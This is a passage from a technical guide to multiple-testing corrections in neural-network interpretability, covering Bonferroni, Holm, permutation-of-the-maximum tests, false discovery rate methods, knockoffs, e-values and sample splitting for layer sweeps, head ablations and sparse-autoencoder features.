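The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. At the 0.05 level, the p-value for each layer must be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, in a sweep over 12 layers, and the p-value for each head must be at most 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, in a sweep over 144 heads. Multiplying each p-value by the number of tests and comparing the result with 0.05 is equivalent. The correction works because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. If each of 12 tests has about a 0.42% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is at most 5%, however the tests are related.

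Holm's method applies the same threshold to the smallest p-value and looser ones to the rest. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/12. If it passes, the second smallest has to be at or below 0.05/11 (0.0045), the third at or below 0.05/10 (0.005), and so on until one fails. That one and all the larger p-values count as not significant. To get adjusted p-values, the researcher multiplies the smallest by 12, the next by 11, and so on, and raises any result lower than the one before it to match that one.

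Holm can safely relax the threshold because it does so only after a result has passed. If that result was real, one fewer candidate remains that could produce a false positive. If it was false, the family already contains an error, and further errors don't raise the family-wise error rate. Holm therefore gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and always finds at least as many results. With 144 heads, though, the gain is tiny. After ten heads have passed, the threshold has risen only from 0.00035 to 0.00037.

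### Why they waste power on neighbouring layers

Both methods guard against the worst case, in which every test adds a separate chance of a false positive. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, work out how overly strict this becomes when tests come in blocks that always agree. If 12 layers form only 3 such blocks, a Bonferroni correction over 12 tests holds the error rate at about 0.05 × 3/12, or 1.25%, instead of the intended 5%, so the researcher misses more real effects.

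Real layers are less extreme. If the scores of 12 useless probes have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, the Bonferroni threshold gives about a 2% chance of a false positive. Dividing the significance level by a number smaller than 12 would make the threshold less strict, but nobody knows in advance how many independent tests a network's layers amount to.

### The permutation test on the maximum

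The permutation test avoids the question by measuring how good the best layer looks when there is nothing to find:

1. Run the sweep and record every layer's score.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that "true" and "false" no longer have anything to do with the statements.
3. Repeat the whole sweep with the shuffled labels, refitting every probe, and keep only the best score.
4. Do this many times, for example 1,000.
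5. Count how often the best score from a shuffled sweep equals or beats the real one, and calculate the p-value with the same formula as for randomised networks.

The researcher also picks the best layer from each shuffled sweep, so the comparison already includes the advantage of picking. The same holds for any other choice the researcher makes, as long as it is repeated on each shuffle. Someone who tried 32 layers, four token positions and three kinds of probe has to run all 384 combinations every time.

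The test accounts for correlation because it applies each shuffle to every layer. If layers 6 and 7 hold nearly the same activations, a shuffle that gives layer 6 a high score by chance will also give layer 7 a high score, so including both hardly raises the best score. Drawing a separate shuffle for each layer would make their chance scores independent and the significance threshold too high.

Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described this approach in a 1993 book, and statisticians call it the *Westfall–Young* procedure. Brain researchers took it up early because neighbouring voxels are correlated, as neighbouring layers are. They first proposed using it for recordings of the brain's electrical activity and then for PET scans, according to *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014). Meinshausen and colleagues prove that when there are many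 tests, few real effects and correlations confined to fairly small blocks, no other method with a single threshold can do noticeably better at the same family-wise error rate. In their simulations, Westfall–Young found 20% to 250% more real effects than Holm.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) applied the test to a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 45 pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". At each of 29 layers, Vicidomini looked for a direction that separates true sentences from false ones. The score was the chance that a random true sentence ranks above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. In 200 shuffled sweeps, the best layer averaged 0.588, and 5% of the sweeps reached 0.664 or more. A researcher who compared the best layer with 0.5 could therefore have mistaken a score of 0.65 for a discovery. The real sweep reached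 0.938, and none of the 200 shuffled sweeps matched it, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005.

### From accuracies to adjusted p-values

Suppose a researcher tests a truth probe at 12 layers on 400 new statements. A useless probe would get 200 right on average, with a standard error of 10. The table shows the six best layers. The last column gives the values that a very large number of shuffles would produce if useless probes at different layers had a correlation of 0.8.

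| Layer | Right out of 400 | Accuracy | Raw p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Maximum test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 228 | 57.0% | 0.0026 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| 8 | 227 | 56.75% | 0.0035 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 226 | 56.5% | 0.0047 | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.022 |
| 9 | 225 | 56.25% | 0.0062 | 0.075 | 0.056 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 223 | 55.75% | 0.011 | 0.13 | 0.086 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 220 | 55.0% | 0.023 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.086 |

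To get the raw p-value for layer 10, the researcher converts its score to standard errors, (223 − 200)/10 = 2.3, and looks up the chance that a normal variable exceeds 2.3, which is 0.011. Bonferroni multiplies this by 12. Holm multiplies it by 8, because four layers had smaller p-values. For the maximum test, the researcher counts the shuffled sweeps in which *any* layer got 223 or more right, which would be about 46 in 1,000.

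At the 0.05 level, two layers are significant under Bonferroni, three under Holm and five under the maximum test. None of the three methods shows that layer 7 is the best, since it beat layer 10 by only five statements.

Identifying which layers contain information, rather than showing only that at least one does, requires an extra condition called *subset pivotality*. Real information at layer 7, for example, must not change how the uninformative layers behave in the test. An ordinary sweep satisfies this condition because each layer's score depends only on the labels and that layer's own activations. The condition can fail if the researcher uses the data to decide what to test. *GLOW* (2026), a method that builds regions of a brain image from the data before testing them, violated it when real effects were strong.

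Scores also have to be comparable across layers. If shuffled scores vary twice as much at layer 30 as at layer 5, most of the shuffled maxima will come from layer 30, and a real but modest effect at layer 5 is unlikely to be detected. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the spread of shuffled results for its measure grew with depth in some models and shrank in another. The remedy is to subtract each layer's average shuffled score and divide by the spread of that layer's shuffled scores before taking the maximum.

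### Several good layers in a row

A rule of thumb used in place of a correction, such as trusting a signal only if it appears at three consecutive layers, can fail when neighbouring layers are strongly correlated. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on artificial data with 65 layers and a weak signal that began at layer 20. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring layers, the rule placed the start of the signal at layer 1. Requiring five consecutive layers gave the right answer.

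They then checked both rules on Boltz-1, a network that predicts protein structure, using probes for the places where other molecules can bind. On shuffled labels, the three-layer rule gave a false alarm in 12% to 17% of sweeps, and the five-layer rule in 4% to 7%, close to the intended 5%. A network with more strongly correlated layers might need a run longer than five. Researchers can test a rule like this by running it on shuffled sweeps and counting the false alarms. Each shuffle must be shared across the layers, because independent shuffles would produce fewer long runs by chance and so underestimate the false alarm rate.

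### Which labels to shuffle

A shuffle has to break the link between activations and labels while leaving the other relationships in the data intact. How to do that depends on whether the labels vary within groups of related examples.

When examples come in groups, the researcher shuffles the labels within each group. Vicidomini swapped "true" and "false" within pairs of sentences about the same subject. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues shuffled labels within each protein, which kept the number of binding sites in every protein the same.

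When every example in a group has the same label, the researcher has to shuffle labels between whole groups. For instance, if an answer has 200 tokens, each labeled by whether the answer is correct, all 200 should get the same new label. Shuffling the tokens separately would treat them as independent, an error called pseudoreplication, and make chance results look highly significant.

Shuffling labels between whole answers also exposes leaks between the training and test data, because a probe that only identifies which answer a token came from will score about as well on shuffled labels as on real ones.

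*Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) uses a permutation test that relabels whole exam subjects. It compares a model's activations on eight subjects that mainly test knowledge with those on eight that mainly test reasoning, using 100 questions from each subject. The researchers ran all 12,870 ways to divide the 16 subjects into two labelled groups of eight, choosing the best place in the network again each time. The probes passed this test in all five models. The test corrects for the search but not for the subjects' wording, which explained much of the result. A probe that saw only the text of the prompts scored 0.755 out of 1, compared with 0.78 to 0.81 for the activations. When the researchers measured only the advantage over the text and applied the Holm correction across the five models, the advantage was not significant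 in any of them.

The number of groups limits how small a p-value such a test can give. With six prompt templates, three for each label, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the names of the two classes doesn't change a probe's accuracy, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, even with a million tokens. For data with several levels, such as tokens within prompts within templates, *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) describes how to use only rearrangements that preserve the relationships at every level.

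Ablating attention heads involves no labels to shuffle, but the researcher can randomly flip the signs of the effects instead. The researcher first records how much ablating each of the 144 heads changes the output on each prompt, then divides each head's average effect by its standard error to get a score. If a head has no effect on average and its effects are symmetric around zero, a change of +0.3 is as likely as −0.3. The researcher can therefore flip the signs of all 144 effects for about half the prompts, chosen at random, recalculate the scores, and record the largest absolute score. Flipping a prompt's effects together preserves the correlation between heads. Thousands of repetitions take almost no time because none requires running the network again.

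### How many shuffles are enough?

With 100 shuffles, as with 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Bonferroni correction over 12 layers raises this to 0.12, so even a probe with perfect accuracy would fail at the 0.05 level. With B shuffles, the smallest possible adjusted p-value is 12/(B + 1), so a researcher needs at least 239 shuffles to bring it down to 0.05.

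| Tests in the sweep | Shuffles needed for Bonferroni or Holm | Shuffles needed for the maximum test |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 239 | 19 |
| 144 heads | 2,879 | 19 |
| 384 probes | 7,679 | 19 |
| 2,400 probes | 47,999 | 19 |

The maximum test needs so few shuffles because it makes one comparison for the whole sweep, so the p-value doesn't have to be multiplied by the number of tests. Nineteen is the minimum for reaching 0.05, and with that few the real sweep has to beat every shuffled one. An estimated p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.015 with 200 shuffles and about 0.007 with 1,000, so 1,000 is a sensible number when the result is close to the threshold.

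In the 2026 study *From Behavior to Mechanism*, researchers trained probes to predict whether Llama 3.3 70B would answer or ask for clarification on 100 prompts. They tested every fourth of the model's 80 layers, with 200 shuffles per layer. From layer 16 onwards, the real accuracy beat all 200 shuffles, which gives p ≈ 0.005. A Bonferroni correction for 20 layers would raise this to 0.1, above the usual 0.05 threshold, though the finding is hardly in doubt, since accuracy reached 0.87 where guessing gives 0.5. If the researchers used the same shuffles at every layer, they could compare 0.87 with each shuffle's best accuracy across the layers. This would give an overall p-value of about 0.005 without any new runs, provided that no shuffle reached 0.87 at any layer.

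Some software wrongly calculates a p-value by dividing the number of shuffles that beat the real result by the total number of shuffles. When no shuffle beats it, the p-value is exactly zero, which remains significant after any correction. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, calculate that with 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes will get a p-value of zero even if none has any effect. In a sweep of 2,400 useless probes with 200 shuffles each, about 12 would.

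Shuffling takes less computing time than it might seem, because the network runs only once and every shuffle reuses the stored activations. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends *ridge regression*, a kind of probe that is quick to refit. The probe's predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so the researcher can calculate the matrix once per layer and multiply it by each new set of shuffled labels. The paper estimates that 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers and 2,000 examples would take seconds on a laptop. Logistic regression, the more common choice, has no such shortcut.

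### Sweeping over randomised networks

To test whether training put the information in the activations, which shuffled labels can't show, the researcher keeps the true labels, randomises the network, and repeats the whole sweep on each randomised copy.

The researcher should measure how many standard deviations each layer's accuracy is above the average for that depth, and use the largest value as the network's score. The average and standard deviation should include the trained network, so that every network is treated the same way. The best raw accuracy is a poor score because information from the words often fades with depth in a random network, so the best random layer is usually an early one. A late layer of the trained network might be far more accurate than the same layer of any random network and still be less accurate than the random networks' first layers.

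The number of draws matters more here, because each randomised network has to process all the examples again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used 100 random copies of the 12-layer BERT. That is too few for any layer to pass a Bonferroni correction, but it would be enough for a test on the largest lead.

The test with random networks shows how much the result depends on the weights for one fixed set of prompts, while the test with shuffled labels shows how easily a pattern could arise by chance in a set of prompts that size. A researcher who claims that a network learned to represent truth should run both. Requiring the claim to pass both tests needs no further correction, because it is less likely to pass two by luck than one.

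### Layers first, then heads

With 144 heads, a researcher can use *hierarchical testing*, which tests whole layers first and then tests heads only in the layers that pass. The first stage might ablate all 12 heads of a layer together and apply the threshold of 0.0042 to each layer. If only layer 9 passes, the second stage tests its 12 heads, again at 0.0042, which is 12 times as lenient as the threshold for testing all 144. The two stages then take 24 ablations per prompt instead of 144.

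The lenient threshold is safe only if the second stage corrects for the heads in every layer that passed. Suppose six layers have real effects and all pass. Testing the heads of each layer at 0.0042 gives up to a 5% chance of a false positive per layer, and so about a one-in-four chance of at least one across the six. Correcting for all 72 heads gives a threshold of 0.0007, which is still twice as lenient as 0.00035. The researcher should run the second stage on new prompts, because a layer may have passed partly due to a head that scored well by chance on the old ones.

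Testing whole layers first, and then only the heads in layers that show an effect, can find more or less than testing every head directly, depending on how the heads work together. If two heads in a layer can stand in for each other, only the test of the whole layer will reveal them. But if one head pushes towards the right answer and another pushes against it, removing both may have no visible effect, and the researcher won't test the heads in that layer.

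### How accurate is the best layer?

Adjusting the p-values does not remove the selection bias in the best layer's accuracy. Choosing the layer on one set of examples and measuring its accuracy on another does. With only a few hundred examples, such a split leaves few for each step, and *nested cross-validation* makes better use of them. Molnar and colleagues call nested cross-validation necessary whenever researchers use data to select a model.

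The researcher divides the examples into five parts and sets one aside. They cross-validate a probe at every layer using only the other four, training on three parts and testing on the fourth in rotation. They choose the layer with the best average score, refit the probe at that layer on all four parts, and score it on the part they set aside. After doing this for each of the five parts, they average the five scores. For 12 layers this takes 245 fits, compared with 60 for ordinary cross-validation.

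In the earlier example, where 12 independent layers all had a true accuracy of 70%, the best one scored about 75% on 200 examples. Nested cross-validation would give about 70% on average, or slightly less because each probe trains on only four-fifths of the data. The best layer may differ between the five rounds, so the result estimates the accuracy of picking the best layer and using it, rather than the accuracy of any particular layer.

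*From Behavior to Mechanism* used nested cross-validation to choose the probe's penalty on large weights, but not to choose the layer. The peak of 0.87 is therefore the highest of 20 scores and probably slightly too high. Since all the tested layers from 36 to 76 scored at least 0.83, choosing among them can't have raised the peak much.

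## Which corrections suit thousands of learned features?

A search through an SAE's dictionary usually produces a list of dozens or hundreds of features for further study, and a few false positives on that list do little harm. It therefore usually makes more sense to limit their expected share of the list (the FDR) than to try to avoid them altogether. Avoiding them matters more in a sweep over layers, which usually ends in a claim about one or two layers, because a single false positive can ruin that claim.

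*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed this error rate partly for screening problems, such as searching many chemicals for possible drugs. Researchers want as many leads as they can get, but too many false ones would overburden the next stage of testing.

Suppose 500 of 32,768 features have a true correlation of 0.1 with a label, the others have none, and a researcher tests them all on 1,000 examples. If the tests are independent, a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level will find about 25 of the 500 and will include any false ones only about 5% of the time. Controlling the FDR at 0.05 will find about 153 of them, along with about 8 false ones. Someone who plans to check every feature with a quick ablation will prefer the second list.

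### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The researcher chooses an FDR, q, and sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. The threshold for the i-th smallest is i × q/m. The researcher finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, then selects the feature with that p-value and every feature before it. Here is an example with ten features and q = 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold? | Selected? |
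|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.050 | No | No |

The fourth feature misses its threshold but is still selected because the fifth passes its own. Bonferroni and Holm would each select only the first two.

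The rule works by estimating what share of the passing features could be false. If all ten features were irrelevant, 10 × 0.023 = 0.23 of them would pass a cut-off of 0.023 on average. Five passed, so about 0.23/5, or 4.6%, of those could be false. Raising the cut-off to 0.041 would add a sixth feature and increase the estimate to 0.41/6, or 6.8%. The procedure picks the highest cut-off that keeps this estimate at or below q.

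The p-value cut-off therefore rises with the number of features that pass. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, it is 0.0000015 if only one feature passes, the same as under Bonferroni. If 300 pass, it is 0.00046, which is 300 times as high.

When few results are strong, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is nearly as strict as Bonferroni. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, ran 60 tests of whether particular changes to a prompt were associated with better or worse performance. Eleven had p-values below 0.05, and two remained significant after the correction. Chance alone would produce about three p-values below 0.05, so some of the other nine results are probably real too.

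### What the guarantee covers

The FDR describes the whole list of selected features, and those near the bottom are less reliable than average. In the example with 500 real features, about 5% of the selected features are false, but one that barely made the list has about a 15% chance of being false.

Benjamini and Hochberg overlook this in their own example, a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. Mortality had the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095, which fails the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 but passes their procedure's threshold of 0.013. They write that the claim of lower mortality now has appropriate support, but the 5% false discovery rate applies to the list of four outcomes, and mortality has the weakest evidence of the four. A researcher who picks one feature from a long list for a paper's title faces the same problem.

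Including obvious differences also weakens the guarantee for the interesting ones. Suppose the deceptive answers in a dataset are formatted differently from the honest ones, and 950 features respond to the formatting. At an FDR of 0.05, a list of 1,000 features could contain 50 false positives, and all 50 could be among the features that seem related to deception.

With 1,000 shuffles of the labels, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001. The procedure accepts a p-value that large only if at least 655 of the 32,768 features pass, so it will select either at least 655 features or none. To find fewer than 655, the researcher needs either many more shuffles or a formula for the p-values.

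Rarely active features can't provide strong enough evidence to pass a correction suited to thousands of tests. If a feature is active on five of 1,000 statements and half the statements are true, all five will be true about 1 time in 32 by chance. Before looking at the labels, researchers can drop every feature that is active on fewer than about a dozen examples. This reduces the number of tests without biasing the results.

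### Correlated features

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests, but SAE features are often correlated. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (2001) that the guarantee also holds under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a high score for an irrelevant feature must not make high scores for other features less likely. For one-sided tests with normally distributed scores, this condition holds if no irrelevant feature's score is negatively correlated with any other score.

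SAE features may not meet this condition. Some SAEs keep only a fixed number of features active at a time, so one active feature can keep another inactive. Two features that split a concept between them may also never be active together.

Benjamini and Yekutieli's version works under any dependence between the tests. The researcher divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m and then follows the usual procedure. For 32,768 features the sum is about 11, so a q of 0.05 becomes 0.0046. In the example with 500 real features, this reduces the number found from about 153 to about 43.

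The stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure gives up a lot of statistical power to protect against a worst case that may not occur. According to Benjamini and Yekutieli, only a bizarre pattern of dependence produces the worst case for a closely related test. A reasonable compromise is to use the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and mark the features that also survive the stricter one.

The stricter version loses far fewer findings when the effects are strong, as in an early use of the procedure in interpretability. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, divided the neurons of image classifiers into groups and tested, for example, whether removing a group did more damage than removing random groups of the same size from the same layer. Of their 80 tests, 40 were significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They noted that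 the correction relies on independence, which their tests lacked because they tested the same networks in several ways. But 35 of the 40 results would also have passed the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version.

Strong correlation causes another problem even when the guarantee holds. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* gives an extreme example in which all the null hypotheses are true and all the p-values are identical. With q = 0.05, the procedure selects nothing in 95% of studies and everything in the other 5%. The share of false positives averages 5%, as guaranteed, but in any single study it is either 0% or 100%. Nearly identical features behave similarly, so a list of 40 related features could consist entirely of false positives.

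One advantage of the FDR is that controlling it separately in several large families of tests also controls it over all of them together. Benjamini and Yekutieli point out that this holds provided that the families contain some real effects. A researcher with 28 dictionaries of 32,768 features can therefore correct within each layer, as long as the report includes every layer.

### Knockoffs

All these procedures start with a separate test of each feature, and such tests will select any feature correlated with a relevant one. Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, encountered this problem when they used SAEs to find what a treatment had changed in a scientific experiment. If an SAE does not separate concepts perfectly, a feature only slightly mixed up with the real effect can appear to respond to the treatment. Their method repeatedly divides the data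 into groups to correct for the effects already found, then tests the remaining features.

*Model-X knockoffs*, which Candès and colleagues published in 2018, offer another way to deal with correlated features. They test whether a feature adds anything to what the other features already reveal about the label:

1. Make a fake copy of every feature, called a *knockoff*, without using the labels. The fakes must have the same correlations with one another as the real features do. Each fake must also have the same correlations with the other real features as its original has. Strictly, swapping any features with their fakes must leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged.
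2. Fit one model that predicts the label from all the real features and all the fakes.
3. For each feature, calculate W, the absolute size of the real feature's weight minus the absolute size of its fake's weight.
4. Select every feature with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest value for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) is at most q.

If a feature adds nothing, the model is as likely to give the larger weight to the fake as to the real feature, so a W of −0.3 is as likely as a W of 0.3. The number of features at or below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones are at or above t. If 40 features have W ≥ 0.2 and 3 have W ≤ −0.2, the ratio is (1 + 3)/40 = 0.1, and the researcher can select all 40 at an FDR of 0.1.

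Statisticians call this threshold rule *knockoff+*. Because of the 1 added in the ratio, it reports either no features or at least ten at a target FDR of 0.1, and either none or at least 20 at 0.05. This makes it a poor choice for a concept that only three or four features represent.

### Knockoffs on a sparse autoencoder

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar applied knockoffs to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. From an SAE with 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation and selected 129 of them at an FDR of 0.1. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and the other 75% do not.

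Reducing the dictionary to 512 features was necessary because the method must estimate how every pair of features varies together, which takes about 131,000 numbers for 512 features and 537 million for the full dictionary. The choice of features did not depend on the labels, so it does not bias the result. But it tends to keep features that are active on many sentences and could miss one that responds only to a rare but informative word such as "masterpiece".

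The fakes are a more serious problem. SAE activations are never negative and are usually zero, and the feature with the third-highest W was active on only 5% of the sentences. Enkhbayar generated the fakes from a normal distribution, so they are often negative and almost never exactly zero. This makes them easy to tell from the originals, so the guarantee no longer applies. Enkhbayar says the approach does not assume normality, which is true of knockoffs in general but not of these fakes.

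The true error rate may still be close to 10%, and a simulation could check this. The researcher would keep the real activations, generate labels that depend on a known set of features, repeat the selection and count the mistakes.

The recipe may also have reduced statistical power. It uses one number to control how much every fake can differ from its original, and that number must be small if any features are nearly redundant. One pair of near-duplicates can therefore make all 512 fakes resemble their originals, which makes it harder for the model to distinguish the real features from the fakes.

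The large difference in W that Enkhbayar reports between selected and unselected features (Cohen's d of 1.79) is weaker evidence than it looks. The features were selected based on W, so the two groups were bound to differ. Splitting normally distributed noise into its top quarter and the rest would give a d of about 2.7 by the same formula.

The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the same sentences that trained the classifier, so it is less informative than accuracy on new sentences would have been. The paper describes this classifier in one place as using only the selected features, and in another as using all 512 features and their fakes. The difference matters because an unpenalised linear classifier trained on 4,096 sentences could label about 72% of them correctly using 1,024 columns of pure noise, compared with about 57% using 129 columns. The penalty on large weights would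 lower both figures.

Enkhbayar drew only one random set of fakes, and another set would give a somewhat different list. Repeating the procedure with, say, 50 sets would show which of the 129 features appear nearly every time.

Some of the 75% of features that failed may still carry information about sentiment. A feature can fail because its effect is too weak to detect, or because another feature carries the same information. If two features respond to the same words of praise, the model may give nearly all the weight to one, and the other will look useless even though it predicts sentiment well on its own.

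Some of the unselected features seem to be relevant. If all 383 were irrelevant, their W values would average zero or slightly less, since the selection removed the highest values. The average in the paper was 0.011, about 2.4 standard errors above zero. Enkhbayar interprets the features with the most negative W as misleading patterns, but under this method irrelevant features should have negative values about half the time.

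### Evidence as a bet

*E-values* let a researcher look at the results, collect more data if they are disappointing, and look again, which neither p-values nor knockoffs allow. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. One way to get an e-value is to start with 1 unit of money, bet against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true, and use the final wealth as the e-value. If the null hypothesis is true, this wealth averages 1, so it can be 20 or more at most one time in 20. An e-value of 20 is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

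Suppose a researcher ablates a feature on one prompt after another. The null hypothesis is that removing the feature is as likely to raise the probability of the right answer as to lower it. The researcher starts with a wealth of 1 and, on each prompt, bets half their current wealth that the probability will fall. If it does, their wealth grows by half, and if not, it shrinks by half. If removing the feature lowers the probability on 80% of prompts, their wealth will typically reach 20 after about 16 prompts.

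Ville's inequality makes it safe to stop at any time. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the researcher's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the betting continues.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applied such bets to a 13-head circuit for the Mary-and-John task. They needed 102 prompts to provide enough evidence that restoring these heads recovered at least 90% of the behaviour on average, while a simpler method that also allows stopping at any time needed 1,875. For scans of many components, Asiaee uses a Bonferroni correction and names FDR control with e-values as the next step.

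### The e-BH rule

That FDR procedure is *e-BH*, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values. The researcher sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(kq), and selects the k features with the largest e-values. With 32,768 features and q = 0.05, selecting a single feature requires an e-value of at least 655,360, but if 100 features are selected, each needs only about 6,554. In the betting example, reaching 655,360 would take about 72 prompts instead of 16.

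The rule keeps the expected share of false positives at or below q under any dependence between features. If the procedure selects k features, each false one adds 1/k to the share of false positives. Every selected feature has an e-value of at least m/(kq), so 1/k is at most q/m times its e-value. The share of false positives is therefore at most q/m times the sum of the e-values of all the irrelevant features. There are at most m of these e-values, and each has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected share is at most q. The last step adds expected values, which is valid however the features are correlated.

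The e-BH procedure has less power than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure when the amount of data is fixed. In the example with 500 real features and 1,000 examples, e-BH would find about 27, hardly more than Bonferroni, even with a bet tuned to the true size of the correlation. With about 1,300 examples, it would find as many as Benjamini–Hochberg finds with 1,000, and the researcher could decide to collect the extra 300 after seeing the first results. In practice, nobody knows the true correlation in advance, so e-BH would lose somewhat more power.

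### Testing features by ablation

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026), a workshop paper, combines e-BH with ablation. For each candidate feature, Khera compares the model's output with and without the feature on the same input and updates a running e-value. E-BH then selects features at an FDR of 0.05.

The procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs on artificial data with known answers, and it found features with large effects more often than those with small ones. Ten runs are too few to rule out a chance as high as about one in four of a false discovery per run, so the mathematical proof is stronger evidence for the error rate than the simulation.

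On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, Khera tested 89 candidates and selected six, each of which must have had an e-value of at least 297 under the e-BH rule. Knockoffs based on a normal distribution selected none. This does not necessarily mean that e-BH is more powerful. If Khera used knockoff+ at 0.05, that procedure could select either no features or at least 20, so it would almost inevitably miss a group of six. Knockoffs also test for an association with a label, whereas Khera's method tests the effect of removing a feature.

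Five of the six selected features already had published descriptions that fit the task, which is encouraging but weak evidence. Ablating a feature can change the output only if the feature is active, and features that are active on sentences about Mary giving John a bottle of milk are likely to have descriptions involving names or giving, even if the model doesn't use them to choose the answer.

The guarantee covers the 89 candidates only if their selection did not depend on the ablation results. As with correlations in very large samples, a researcher who keeps betting will eventually find nearly every active feature significant, unless the test is for an effect above some minimum size.

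### What counts as a discovery

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts p-values from any test, so the meaning of a discovery depends on what the researcher tested. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied it to ablations of features that respond to a single word. Removing such features significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of the 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer they tested. The effects were real, but with SAEs from Llama Scope, something else usually made up for the loss, and the word returned to within a factor of two of its previous rank in 96–98% of cases.

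Associations can also be a poor guide to the effects of an intervention. Guo and colleagues chose up to ten features per task, either by their correlation with the model's output or by a gradient-based estimate of the effect of removing them. On new prompts, ablating the features chosen by gradients changed the output more than ablating those chosen by correlation, for every combination of model and task. Controlling the FDR would not have removed this difference, because the correlations were real.

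*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) calls a feature a "candidate" if it is associated with a concept, "validated" if it survives tests on other data and against matched controls, and "causal" only if it also passes intervention tests.

| Method | Main assumption | Power | Main cost | What a discovery means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Independent or positively dependent tests | About 153 of 500 in the example | Very little once the p-values exist | Usually an association with a label |
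| Benjamini–Yekutieli | Valid p-values | About 43 of 500 | The same | The same |
| Knockoff+ | An accurate model of how the features vary together | Low if features are near-duplicates or fewer than 1/q of them matter | Making the fakes and fitting a model with twice as many inputs | The feature adds information beyond the other features tested |
| e-BH with ablations | Bets that are fair under the null hypothesis | About 27 of 500 for a fixed sample of this size, but more data can be added at any time | A separate run for each feature and prompt | Removing the feature changes the output |

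Compute usually limits how many features a researcher can test by ablation. Running a network on 1,000 prompts gives the activations of every feature at once, whereas ablating 32,768 features on 72 prompts each takes about 2.4 million runs. Most researchers will therefore need to choose a smaller set of candidates first. Gradients are better than correlations for choosing features that are likely to affect the output. The researcher should then run the ablations on new prompts, as in the two-stage test of layers and heads.

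## How can a feature or circuit found by search be confirmed?

Testing the chosen features or circuits on data that was not used to choose them avoids two problems with correcting for the number of tests. The correction leaves the best scores inflated, and no formula can account for a researcher choosing features partly by eye.

### Searching on one half, testing on the other

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 independent prompts and wants to know which of 32,768 features correlate with deception. In *sample splitting*, the researcher ranks all the features on 500 prompts, keeps the 20 with the strongest correlations, and tests only those 20 on the other 500. The Bonferroni threshold for the second step is 0.05/20 = 0.0025 instead of 0.05/32,768 = 0.0000015. If all 20 features are noise, the chance that any of them passes is at most 5%.

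Splitting the data allows a more lenient threshold in the second half, but each half has fewer prompts, which reduces power. In a single test on all 1,000 prompts, a feature needs a correlation of about 0.152 to pass the full correction. With the split, it needs about 0.153 on the first half to reach the top 20, and then 0.135 on the second half. The table shows the chance of finding one feature with a true correlation of 0.15 among independent irrelevant ones.

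| Design | Chance of finding the feature |
|---|---|
| Test every feature on all 1,000 prompts | 48% |
| Search on 500, test the top 20 on the other 500 | 30% |
| Search on 1,000, test the top 20 on 1,000 new prompts | 87% |
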